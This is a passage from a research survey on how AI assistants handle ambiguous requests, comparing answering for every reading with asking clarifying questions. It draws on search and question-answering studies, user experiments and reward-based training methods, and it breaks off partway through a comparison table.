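Search researchers distinguish two kinds of underspecified query. An ambiguous query has unrelated readings, such as "penguins" for the bird or the Pittsburgh ice hockey team. A faceted query has one subject with several aspects, such as the bird's habitat, diet and appearance. Diversifying results to cover several readings or aspects has helped much more with faceted queries than with ambiguous ones.

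*IntenT5* (MacAvaney, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) compared faceted and ambiguous queries, using 300 queries from six years of TREC tests. It re-ranked the results using lists of possible intents from a language model, Google's search suggestions or the test's own answer key. With a ranker that matches words, the answer key's intents raised α-nDCG from 0.38 to 0.46 on faceted queries and from 0.25 to 0.29 on ambiguous ones, but only the first gain was statistically significant. With ColBERT, a neural ranker, the same intents raised the faceted score from 0.42 to 0.47 but lowered the ambiguous score from 0.33 to 0.31. Even a correct list of intents therefore didn't reliably help with ambiguous queries, although the test included only 62 of them, against 189 faceted ones, and could have missed a modest gain.

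Answering for every member is difficult partly because neural rankers tend to favor one sense of a short query. For "penguins", one ranker ranked the first page about the hockey team 158th.

Requests that name a category fall between the two kinds. Someone asking about "my statin" needs the answer for one drug, like a user with an ambiguous query, but statins are closely related and a single page often covers several of them. So categories are probably easier to cover than unrelated senses of a word, though these tests didn't measure the two separately.

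Searching for each reading by name also helps. In *Understanding the User*, Anand, V and Leonhardt (2024) built a test from 24 queries with 69 intents in total. When they searched for each intent separately and merged the lists, α-nDCG rose from 0.14 to 0.25 with a word-matching ranker and from 0.11 to 0.38 with a neural one. An assistant that looks up "alcohol and blood thinners" could do the same by searching separately for warfarin, apixaban and clopidogrel, which would make it less likely to read only about warfarin.

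Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) point out in *ConvAI3* that the method is harder to use in conversation. One reason is that a results page gives each item its own title and source, so a user can quickly skip the wrong ones, while a chat reply is one continuous text unless the assistant divides it up.

### Paragraphs that cover every reading

In early question-answering research, *AmbigQA* (2020) gave users a list of rewritten questions with their answers, which it presented as a complete and immediate alternative to a clarifying question. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues argued in *ASQA* (2022) that a list isn't enough for people who don't know why their question has several answers. For example, a list of France's two rulers in 1830 and their dates leaves out the revolution that replaced one with the other.

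They therefore paid trained annotators to write a paragraph for each of 6,316 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. The paragraph had to contain every answer, explain where the ambiguity came from and how the answers relate, read fluently, and rest on Wikipedia. The researchers left out questions with more than six readings because they doubted that a coherent paragraph could hold them all. (One question had 46.)

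To score a paragraph, a second model tries to answer each of the narrower questions from it. Paragraphs by annotators who had the list of readings scored 77 out of 100. Those by people who had only the question and could search scored 39, and the best system that had to find its own sources scored 26. So a person asked to cover every reading will also miss many of them, at least by AmbigQA's generous count of readings.

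The system was T5, which is far weaker than current models, but its mistakes are still worth looking for. Its answer about who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, included a 2016 election that never happened and named the loser of the 2017 race as the winner. Its answer about the husband of the "mother of dragons" switched partway through from *A Song of Ice and Fire* to a different book series. Another answer gave one correct date for a change to the American Pledge of Allegiance but omitted the other dates and the words the user had asked about.

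The researchers also compared answers by hand, without knowing their source. Raw Wikipedia passages, which averaged 197 words, covered 36% of the readings, and T5's answers of about 63 words covered 26%. The judges liked the two about equally, which suggests that extra length can cancel out the benefit of extra coverage. They much preferred the annotators' paragraphs, which averaged 65 words and covered 94%. However, the comparison used only 45 questions, and the researchers were the judges.

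### Training a model to pair readings with answers

Saparina and Lapata object that such paragraphs are wordy and don't state the readings. They prefer numbered lists of readings and answers, and their method, IntentRL, trains a model to write them. In one example, a passage describes the states that ruled Silesia, a region of Central Europe. The user asks when Bohemia ruled it and then "What other state ruled it?" The second question could mean the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the state after it (the early Polish state) or the ruler in the 14th century (the Holy Roman Empire).

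They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 4B Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For each question the model writes 16 responses, and a program scores them against the accepted answers. The score depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

- Ambiguous question: R = (1 / |A|) × Σ sim(p, a)
- Clear question: R = (1 / |P|) × Σ sim(p, a)

A is the set of accepted answers, P is the set of answers the model gave, and sim(p, a) measures from 0 to 1 how well a given answer matches an accepted one. The program pairs each given answer with at most one accepted answer, choosing the pairs that make the sum largest, so a model can't get credit twice by repeating itself. For database questions, sim is 1 if two queries return the same data and 0 otherwise. For conversation, sim is the overlap in words, a cruder measure that gives "Poland" a 0 against "the early Polish state".

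Suppose the model answers the Silesia question with Greater Moravia, the Holy Roman Empire and Prussia. The first two are among the three accepted answers, so the reward is 2/3. Including Prussia, which isn't accepted, doesn't lower the reward, because the first formula divides by the number of accepted answers. Now suppose the user asks in which century Bohemia held power. The only accepted answer is the 10th. Giving it alone earns 1, and adding a wrong century reduces the reward to 0.5. The model thus learns to list many answers when a question is ambiguous and to give one when it is clear.

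Training needs only the accepted answers, not labelled readings or clarifying questions, but the mix of examples matters. Clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones in the data, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until there were three for every clear one. Without this step, the model went back to giving single answers and found every reading for 9% of ambiguous database questions instead of 74%.

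In the table, "all found" is the share of ambiguous questions for which a model gave every accepted answer. "Precision" is the share of the model's answers that were right when the question was clear.

| Model | Conversation: all found | Conversation: precision | Database: all found | Database: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructed to list readings | 46% | 41% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B, same instruction | 46% | 42% | 18% | 58% |
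| GPT-5.4, same instruction, high effort | not tested | not tested | 16% | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate examples | 20% | 71% | 59% | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 61% | 41% | 74% | 75% |

IntentRL found every reading far more often than much larger models did. That comparison favours IntentRL because it had trained on questions from the same collection, while GPT-5.4 was given only an instruction. The comparison is probably fairer on a different set of database questions, which none of the models had trained on. There, IntentRL found every reading for 49% of the questions, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 for 38%, and the model trained by imitation for only 9%.

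Precision in conversation is weak, at 41%, so a user who asks a clear question will often get unwanted alternatives, though training didn't make this worse. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. That is reasonable for a short list with clear labels, but each unneeded reading gives the user a chance to pick the wrong one.

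Running a model several times doesn't reliably produce the readings that a single answer leaves out. Saparina and Lapata sampled ten answers to each question from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Together, the answers covered every reading for 19% of the ambiguous conversation questions and none of the database ones. The model kept giving the same reading, so a developer can't count on differences between answers to reveal that it is defaulting to one.

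They also recruited annotators online to check the labels in 172 pairs from 60 ambiguous questions, with three people judging each pair. The annotators decided whether the stated reading explained its answer, even if the answer was wrong, and said yes in 90% of judgments for conversation and 92% for databases. Some of the failed labels consisted only of "The question is ambiguous". In the example about horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget, four of the five listed readings were the same query in different words. A program can catch such duplicates by running the queries, but duplicates in prose are harder to detect.

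The annotators were acting as judges, though, not as users with their own questions, and nobody measured whether a user could use the labels to find the right line. A version of IntentRL that listed answers without labels found every reading about as often, so the labels did little for coverage and their value lies in helping the reader choose.

Saparina and Lapata also report that lists beat clarifying questions, with 61% of conversation questions fully covered against 55% for the best questioning version. This is weak evidence against asking, because they hadn't trained any model to ask, and a simulated user had to produce every possible reply, so the score fell whenever the simulation missed one. They favour a hybrid that shows the readings as options and lets the user type something else.

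### Few answers, short answers, familiar labels

These studies, together with the earlier estimates of what extra words cost the user, suggest three conditions for answering for every member.

Answering for every member works best when there are few different answers. The number of members matters less, because an assistant can group those that share an answer. For example, the five statins described earlier need only three lines on grapefruit juice, because pravastatin, rosuvastatin and fluvastatin share an answer. No study has established how many lines are too many. ASQA's limit of six and IntentRL's limit of five suited their data and methods, and neither was based on observing readers.

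More lines also mean more chances of a mistake. If each line is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a five-line answer is entirely right 77% of the time. The nursing student, who needs all five lines, therefore faces a 23% risk of at least one error, while a patient who uses only the line for their own drug faces the same 5% risk as with a single answer.

Each answer should be short, such as a single sentence, so that the list is easy to scan. The evidence is the ASQA comparison, in which judges gave long passages no credit for covering more.

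Users must also be able to recognise which line applies to them. "Warfarin" and "apixaban" work as labels because those names are on the box, whereas "vitamin K antagonist" means nothing to most patients. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), which tested ways for people to tell a program-writing system what they wanted, indirectly supports giving people options to recognise. Participants answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions that asked them to work out the program's output for a given input. Recognising a drug's name is a different task, so this is only suggestive.

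### Three requests

"What do people say in Portuguese when they answer the phone?" meets all three conditions. An assistant can reply, "People say 'Alô?' in Brazil and 'Estou?' in Portugal." The user knows which country they have in mind, and reading both answers takes a second, which is less time than a clarifying question would take.

"How do I spell my name in sign language?" fails the first two conditions. There are well over a hundred sign languages, and each answer needs a handshape for every letter. Manual alphabets can differ even between English-speaking countries. For example, American Sign Language spells with one hand and British Sign Language with two. The labels are easy because most sign languages are named after countries or regions, which also makes it easy to ask a question such as "Which country does the person you'll be signing with live in?" The question also shows someone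 who thought sign language was universal that it isn't. A model can learn to switch from listing to asking in such cases. *AQuA* (2026) trained two small models that tend to ask for clarification when a question about a picture is highly ambiguous. After one hint, they answered 80% and 73% of 100 such questions correctly.

Even when the three conditions are met, answering for every member can fail if the user needs a contract clause. Suppose an employer asks for a clause that stops staff from joining a competitor. California generally treats such clauses as void, while Germany allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. The answer might cover only these two places, which have familiar names, and include one short clause, for Germany. But the contract can hold only one version, and an employer who uses the German clause for a worker in California gets a term that a court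 won't enforce. In the tests on China, California and Germany, models also matched correct legal outcomes to the wrong places, and the employer may not be able to detect such a mistake.

An assistant can still explain in two sentences that the rules differ, then ask where the employee will work before drafting anything. Answering for every member suits requests for information better than requests for a single finished piece of work. The exception is work that is quick to produce twice and easy to compare, such as a headline.

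### Three layouts

Saparina and Lapata compared formats using only automatic measures and describe users' preferences as an open question, so the advice below rests mostly on judgement. The examples all answer "Can I eat spinach on blood thinners?"

The assistant can start with what holds for every member and then give the differences: "You don't have to give up spinach with any of the common blood thinners. If you take warfarin, keep the amount steady from week to week. If you take apixaban or clopidogrel, the amount doesn't matter." This suits the carer, who learns that the drugs differ, and the student, who wanted the general picture. It also follows ASQA's principle that an answer should explain how its parts relate. It works only if the statement about every member is useful. "Some statins interact with grapefruit and some don't" is a poor opening for someone deciding whether to drink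 grapefruit juice, unless the drug names follow immediately.

A table works better when members differ on several points:

| Blood thinner | Spinach | Regular blood tests to set the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Keep the amount steady | Yes |
| Apixaban | No limit | No |
| Clopidogrel | No limit | No |

The student can compare the drugs by reading down a column, and a patient can read one row. A voice assistant can't display a table, and a wide one may not fit on a phone. Short cells also leave out qualifications, so a table is a bad place for advice that depends on the patient's kidney function or other medicines.

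The third layout gives the most likely answer first, then a line on the others: "If you take warfarin, keep the amount of spinach steady. Apixaban and clopidogrel have no such limit." Most users then find their answer at once, which is also why search engines put the most popular reading first. This layout suits a request that has one dominant reading and where a wrong guess would do little harm, such as a request for the Portuguese word for "bus": "In Brazil, 'ônibus' (in Portugal, 'autocarro')."

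Answering for every member works less well when people stop reading after the first line, as some do, so the condition should come before the answer. A hurried reader could act on "Keep the amount steady if you take warfarin" before reaching the drug's name. If the line starts with "If you take warfarin", people on other drugs know to look for their own line. If someone who stops early could still come to harm, the assistant should start with what is true whichever drug they take.

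## How do users react to being asked?

A clarifying question helps only if the user notices it and answers it correctly. It can also change how carefully the user reads the answer that follows. The largest record of how people respond comes from search, because Microsoft's Bing was showing clarifying questions above its results by 2020.

### Questions above the search results

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) analysed 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a clarifying question with up to five clickable answers. Users could ignore the question and go straight to the results, and most seem to have done so. The paper gives only relative click rates, but Tavakoli and colleagues report that in MIMICS-Click, a public dataset of such questions, only about 17% of search-question pairs received any engagement.

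Click rates for different wordings differed by as much as 500%. People clicked far more often on "What are you trying to do?" than on "Which ___ do you mean?", the natural wording for a category request. The wording may not be the cause, because Bing showed the two questions after different searches. People clicked about half as often after ambiguous searches as after faceted ones. Zamani and colleagues suggest that ambiguous searches often have one dominant reading, which the top result already covers.

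People who had typed a full question clicked 64% more often than other users. Chat users mostly write in sentences, so they may be more willing to answer than these figures suggest.

When people did use the question, they showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing's users overall, judged by signs such as leaving a result quickly or rewording the search within minutes. Zamani and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fully fair, because Bing showed questions for only some searches. People who choose to click may also differ from those who don't.

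### Good and poor questions

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people web search tasks and controlled which clarifying questions they saw. One task was to find out about the city of Bellevue in Washington state. A good question for this task was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the right city among five options. A middling one asked whether the user needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

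| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Relevant pages found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.7 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 2.0 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 1.9 |
| One after every search, including a good one | 3.32 | 1.4 |

Good questions raised satisfaction and helped people find relevant pages slightly faster, but only when the system didn't ask after every search. Poor questions lowered satisfaction without slowing people down, so a user's annoyance is not a reliable sign that a question did practical harm. A poor question also had a lasting effect, as people rated sessions 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one and 3.33 when it followed another good one.

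These differences are small for a study of this size. Neither the number of relevant pages nor the time spent differed significantly from the group without questions. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) also found that good questions improved performance and satisfaction, but that middling ones were harmful. "Do you mean simvastatin?" is a good question when the guess is right, but it resembles the one about Nebraska if the guess is wrong.

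### People check less after being asked

The search studies measured whether questions helped people find information, not whether people noticed mistakes in an answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people. Each used an AI assistant for three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before getting each answer, and the other half got the answer straight away.

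Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the user could either install it or pay someone else to. The assistant asked about two of the three preferences, each time offering two options with a benefit and a drawback for each.

The answers were about 200 words long and always followed people's stated preferences, but two of the three answers each person received broke one requirement. For example, one answer recommended fitting the lock oneself, as the user had asked, but with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch these errors by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. For people who had answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it hadn't.

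| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Found the answer useful (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
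| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in how useful they found the answers was not significant.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the answers fitted people's preferences better. Participants who had been asked requested a change for reasons of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for those who had not. The better fit doesn't explain why they were also more willing to accept a bracket that would arrive a week late.

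People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the wrong answers when the error was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. People who hadn't been asked anything accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance came from errors in the parts that the questions covered. People also named the error less often when it was in one of those parts (23% of answers, against 37%).

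The evidence that questions made people worse at noticing errors overall is weaker. Participants named the error in 30% of wrong answers after questions and 38% without them, which was not a significant difference. People kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases even when they later said they had noticed the problem, and in 90% of cases when they said they had only suspected one.

General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, although 81% of the users who were asked questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final answer more. A developer who surveyed users only about general trust would have missed the change in users' behaviour.

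Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is grounding, meaning that a matter feels settled once the assistant has asked about it and the user has replied. The second is that a paragraph built on the user's own choice looks right at a glance. The experiment can't separate the two because the parts the assistant asked about always followed the user's choice, while the other part followed an option picked at random.

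The decision had no real consequences for anyone in the study, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. The errors were also fairly visible. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the assistant's source.

### What this could mean for "Which country?"

Suppose the Chinese speaker in Munich asks about overtime, and the assistant asks which country they work in. They reply "Germany" and get an answer about German law. Because the country is settled, they may check the answer less than if the assistant had never asked. But the answer can still be wrong, because models sometimes attribute a rule to the wrong jurisdiction even when the request names the right one. A mistake about the law is also closer to the factual errors that almost nobody in the pilot caught.

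This is an inference, because Zheng and colleagues asked about preferences, where either option was acceptable, rather than about members of a category. The effect could be weaker for countries, since someone who has just typed "Germany" might quickly notice the name of a Chinese agency.

Asking can be worthwhile even if the effect is the same. At the rates in this experiment, asking would have to make wrong answers about a quarter rarer to keep users from accepting more of them (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75), or about a third rarer if all the remaining errors were in the part the assistant had asked about. Learning the country should easily achieve that when the assistant would otherwise guess among several. A question that barely improves the answer could leave users worse off, even though they would be happier with it.

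Zheng and colleagues suggest showing users what the exchange has settled and what remains open. For the worker in Munich, the assistant could write, "This is the general rule in Germany. I haven't seen your contract or any collective agreement, and either could change it." They also suggest that the system take more care to check the parts it asked about, since users are least likely to check those themselves.

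### How many questions do people answer?

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, used a simulated online shop to test people's patience with questions. About 100 people each read a product description, which then disappeared from the screen. The system tried to find the product by asking whether various features were relevant to it, and people could reply "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each reply it showed the 16 most likely products, and people could stop at any time.

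In one version, the system corrected any wrong replies before using them, and people answered a median of 7 questions per product. In the other, it used the replies as given, so it took longer to find the product, and the median rose to 14. In the first version, 77% of people stopped because they had found the product, and 14% said they had got tired. In the second, 38% stopped because they had found it, 34% were tired and 22% said the questions were irrelevant.

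These medians are probably too high for a chat assistant. The researchers paid people to take part, each question took about five seconds, and the pictures showed whether the search was getting closer. Someone who asks about overtime and gets seven questions in a row has no such sign of progress. The difference between the two versions may be more widely useful, since it suggests that people tire sooner when their replies don't seem to help.

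In the first version, 98% of people said the questions were easy, but 17% of the replies contradicted the description they had just read, and they weren't sure about another 10%. In the second version, 12% of replies were wrong. If each reply has a 12% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an assistant that asks four questions has a 40% chance of receiving at least one wrong reply. The risk should be lower for many category questions, because people know which country they live in better than they remember a product's features. The errors clustered in a few questions that almost everyone got wrong, which suggests that unclear wording caused some of them.

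### Before the answer or after it

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which people asked an assistant about their own health. In the first study, ten people tried two versions of the assistant. One answered immediately and then asked questions, and the other asked questions for several turns before it answered. Eight people preferred the version that asked first, and one of them said it was more like talking to a doctor.

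In the second study, the assistant gave longer answers, with its questions either at the end or in the middle. Only one of ten participants directly answered any of them. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". Participants still said they valued the long answers. An assistant that answers first and asks afterwards can therefore please its users without learning which member of the category they mean.

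The researchers then tried putting the questions in the main chat and the current answer in a column beside it. In the last study, 130 people compared this new version with an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose first replies included a specific clarifying question only 8% of the time. They preferred the new version for its helpfulness and how well it fitted their situation. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose next time, so the enthusiasm of the first ten participants is a poor guide to what people would keep using. The two versions also differed in layout, so the questions may not fully explain the preferences.

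Timing may also affect effort. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and others, *Ask Before or After?*, which found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but also require more mental effort.

### Open questions and offered options

Bing's questions always came with options, so their click rates don't show how people would have responded to a blank text box. Even with options, the broad question "What would you like to know about ___?", one of the most common wordings, had a relatively low click rate. The number of options made little difference, with two drawing slightly fewer clicks than average and three, four or five drawing slightly more.

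Questions that offer options can also be easy to answer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, only 17% of the people who chose between two options agreed that answering took extra effort.

But how a system presents options can influence which one users choose. Zamani and colleagues compared cases in which Bing had shown the same options with two adjacent ones swapped. In questions with two or three options, an option got more clicks in the earlier position in 56% to 58% of cases. With five options the effect almost disappeared, but options that took up more space on the screen got more clicks. A user who isn't sure which blood thinner they take could be swayed in the same way, so the list should include "I don't know".

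When people used Bing's questions, they clicked on more than one option 7.3% of the time. Zamani and colleagues think many of these people wanted to explore the alternatives. The nursing student who asks about blood thinners would probably do the same, and a chat assistant that accepts only one choice would make that harder.

Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) tested clarifying questions with images in *Do Images Clarify?* and concluded that the format should depend on the search and the user. A photograph of a medicine box, for example, might help someone who recognises the packet but not the name.

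### Different users, and voice

In the health study, the benefit of asking questions depended on what people wanted. Those trying to explain a symptom had longer conversations with the assistant that asked questions (5.0 turns, compared with 3.3 with ordinary Gemini). Those with other needs, such as learning about a diet, had slightly shorter ones, though that difference could be due to chance. In the second study, the people who preferred ordinary Gemini generally felt their question didn't need narrowing down, and they often left after one or two turns.

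A user's reaction to one question also helps predict their reaction to the next. Zou, Sun and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a user would click on a clarifying question, and it was right 75.5% of the time. Without data on how long the user's mouse pointer had rested on earlier questions, its accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. A chat assistant can't usually track a pointer, but it can see whether the user answered its last question.

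There is less evidence about voice assistants. Zamani and colleagues cite earlier work by Kiesel and others, which concluded that people like a voice system to ask when a request is unclear, but that is a stated preference. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people using a search page can skip the question and go to the results, whereas a spoken system has to decide at each step whether to ask or answer. A driver who hears an irrelevant question has to deal with it before getting anything useful. Studies on screens therefore probably underestimate how much a poor question inconveniences someone who is only listening.

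## How are models trained to choose between answering and asking?

A clarifying question helps only after the user replies, but developers usually train chat assistants on ratings made before that reply. Once a model has learned to predict text, raters read conversations and rank several candidates for the assistant's next message. The developer then trains the model to write messages like those the raters ranked highest.

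Suppose a rater compares two replies to "Can I take my statin with grapefruit?" One explains how grapefruit affects statins and advises against it. The other asks, "Which statin do you take?" The explanation looks complete, while the question gives the user no information yet, and the rater never sees the answer that would have followed. A rater who doesn't know that statins differ has no reason to prefer the question.

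Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why assistants so often assume one reading and answer without asking. They also criticise the practice of combining raters' judgements by majority vote. If four out of five raters have Brazil in mind when they judge a translation into "Portuguese", the Brazilian version wins and the fifth rater's objection has no effect on the model.

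### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

The solution that Zhang and colleagues propose is to continue the conversation before ranking the replies. People could do this, but the researchers used simulated users:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. Simulated users, one for each accepted answer, reply to every question.
3. The model answers each user in the light of that reply.
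4. A program scores each question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and the direct answer by the share it satisfies.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely and the other less likely, a technique called direct preference optimization (DPO).

When a direct answer and a clarifying question would satisfy the same share of users, the direct answer is preferred. For the grapefruit question, suppose one user takes simvastatin and another takes pravastatin. "No, avoid it" satisfies only one of them, while "Which statin do you take?" leads to the right answer for both. A vaguer question, such as "Can you tell me more?", might also satisfy only one, and then the direct answer would be preferred. If both users ask whether to tell their surgeon about a blood thinner, "yes" satisfies both, so the model should answer directly because a clarifying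 question could do no better.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on questions from AmbigQA and Natural Questions, after GPT-4 wrote example clarifying questions for them to imitate. The table shows the results on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The F1 score compares the answers users received with the accepted answers, and 100 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
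| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking clarifying questions by the final answer they led to beat ranking them as single replies by 4 to 6 points. To rank them as single replies, the researchers used an existing model trained on over 3.8 million preferences between single replies from various language models. The comparison shows that such preferences are a poor basis for choosing useful questions. It is plausible that raters also prefer answers over questions, but the comparison doesn't measure that preference because the model ranked only questions.

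The models learned what to ask much better than when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose asked for clarification on 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, while asking on a random 56% would have scored 23.4. Its decisions matched the human labels of ambiguous and clear questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions.

Asking also improved scores on questions with only one accepted answer, where it shouldn't have helped. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recall an answer. Another possibility is that the simulated users gave hints, since they knew the expected answer and people asking real questions don't. The program threw out replies that contained the answer, but not ones that only pointed towards it.

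Two years later, clarifying questions are still rare in practice according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026).

### A price for each question and each word

Zhang and colleagues' model can only answer or ask. Berant and colleagues also let the assistant answer several interpretations of a request at once, and their instructions to it set a penalty for each question it asks and each word it writes. Changing these penalties lets the same model behave differently for a driver and for someone at a desk.

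The assistant practises with a simulated user, played by the same language model, Gemma 2 9B. The simulated user receives an ambiguous question, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, and one reading of it, such as the women's team. It sends the assistant only the question. If the assistant asks for clarification, the simulated user replies according to its reading, without repeating that reading in full. When the assistant answers, the simulated user works out a final answer using only what the assistant wrote. If the assistant's answer covers both teams, the simulated user picks the women's figure.

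The reward for a conversation is

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the assistant's final answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100 by how much the words of the simulated user's final answer overlap with those of the correct answer. During training, α is 0, 2 or 20 and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The assistant can ask at most one question.

One example in the assistant's instructions is the question "When did the first Harry Potter come out?", which could refer to the book or the film. The table shows the expected reward if both meanings are equally likely, the model can give both years correctly, and answering for both takes 15 words instead of one. The first two rows use penalties from the instructions, and the third uses invented ones.

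| Price per question (α) | Price per word (β) | Guess | Ask, then answer | Answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | **98.5** |
| 0.1 | 1 | 49 | **98.9** | 85 |
| 60 | 5 | **45** | 35 | 25 |

In practice, a question gains far less than 50 points, because the model often can't answer correctly even after the user has clarified. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, always asking raised the untrained model's accuracy only from 14.3 to 16.3, so asking was rarely worth a penalty of 20 points. A model trained this way learns to ask when it can use the reply. If it can answer few questions about a class of drugs correctly, it gains little by asking which one the user takes, even if the drugs differ greatly.

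### Keeping lucky guesses out of the training data

Training on the highest-scoring conversations would reward luck. If the simulated user happened to mean the men's team and the assistant guessed the men's team, the guess would score higher than a question, and the model would learn to guess. Berant and colleagues avoid this by choosing the type of response before they choose the conversation:

1. The assistant and the simulated user hold 192 conversations about each question, with varying readings and prices.
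2. For each pair of prices, a program groups the conversations by what the assistant did. It could answer for one reading or for several, and could ask a question first or not, which makes four possible sequences.
3. The program averages the reward of each sequence within every reading, then across the readings, and selects the sequence with the highest average.
4. For each reading, it keeps the best conversation that followed that sequence, and the model trains on the assistant's side of it.

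The whole procedure, a form of reinforced self-training, runs three times, each time with the newly trained model. The grouping made a large difference on AmbigQA, where the average reward for ambiguous questions after one round was 2.0 with it and −11.5 without it.

The researchers also trained a version on PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. Only the assistant can see the report. The question "What was the net carrying amount of long-term debt?" is ambiguous if the report's table has columns for 2018 and 2019. This is closer to the carer's position than AmbigQA is, because only the assistant knows which distinctions matter.

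In the table below, accuracy is for ambiguous questions. "Asks" gives the share of questions on which the assistant sought clarification, first for ambiguous questions and then for clear ones. All figures are averages over the nine pairs of prices.

| Assistant | AmbigQA: accuracy | AmbigQA: asks | PACIFIC: accuracy | PACIFIC: asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 14.3 | 0%, 0% | 52.3 | 0%, 0% |
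| Always asks | 16.3 | 100%, 100% | 62.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Trained only on good direct answers | 16.4 | 9%, 2% | 57.6 | 14%, 5% |
| Trained with prices | 19.9 | 40%, 26% | 65.7 | 43%, 21% |

The model trained with penalties for asking was the most accurate on both datasets, and on PACIFIC it beat the assistant that always asked while asking less than half as often. Training on direct answers alone gave about two of the 5.6 points it gained on AmbigQA, so some of that gain has nothing to do with ambiguity. The model also asked for clarification on about a quarter of the clear AmbigQA questions, partly because asking carried no penalty in a third of the conversations. Even a version that picked the best sequence with hindsight asked for clarification on about 20% of them.

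### Do models respond to a stated price?

The trained model asked a question in 55% of AmbigQA conversations when there was no penalty for asking, and in 18% when the penalty was 20 points. Answers covering several interpretations fell from 29% to 9% as the penalty per word rose from 0.1 to 5. The model also behaved sensibly with penalties that weren't used in training.

Berant and colleagues gave the same instructions to two Gemini models without training them. As the penalty for asking a clarifying question rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, in 50% of conversations instead of 24%. The penalty for each word hardly changed its behavior. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty for questions rose, falling from 34% to 22%, but it still answered for several readings in 58% of conversations at the highest penalty per word. Both models answered ambiguous questions more accurately than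 the trained Gemma model (24.0 and 30.6, against 19.9) but earned much lower rewards. Google has since released stronger models, which may do better.

The trained model was less reliable on individual questions than these averages suggest. When raising the penalty for asking a question from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the model asked, it made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. For the penalty on words, the figures were 9% and 14%.

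Training with this reward would probably also discourage the assistant from stating its assumptions. The conversation ends with the assistant's answer, so the simulated user has no chance to object to a wrong assumption. Including "Assuming you mean the men's team" therefore adds six words to the answer without increasing the reward.

### Other ways to reward a question

Later methods differ mainly in what the model practises on and what earns a reward. ACT (action-based contrastive self-training), from *Learning to Clarify* (2024), needs conversations in which each turn is labelled as one for asking or for answering. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that makes bookings. CIGAsk, from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), has separate rewards for when and how to ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*,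 M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) taught an assistant to ask people about a picture they want.

| Method | Practice data | What earns a reward | Main result |
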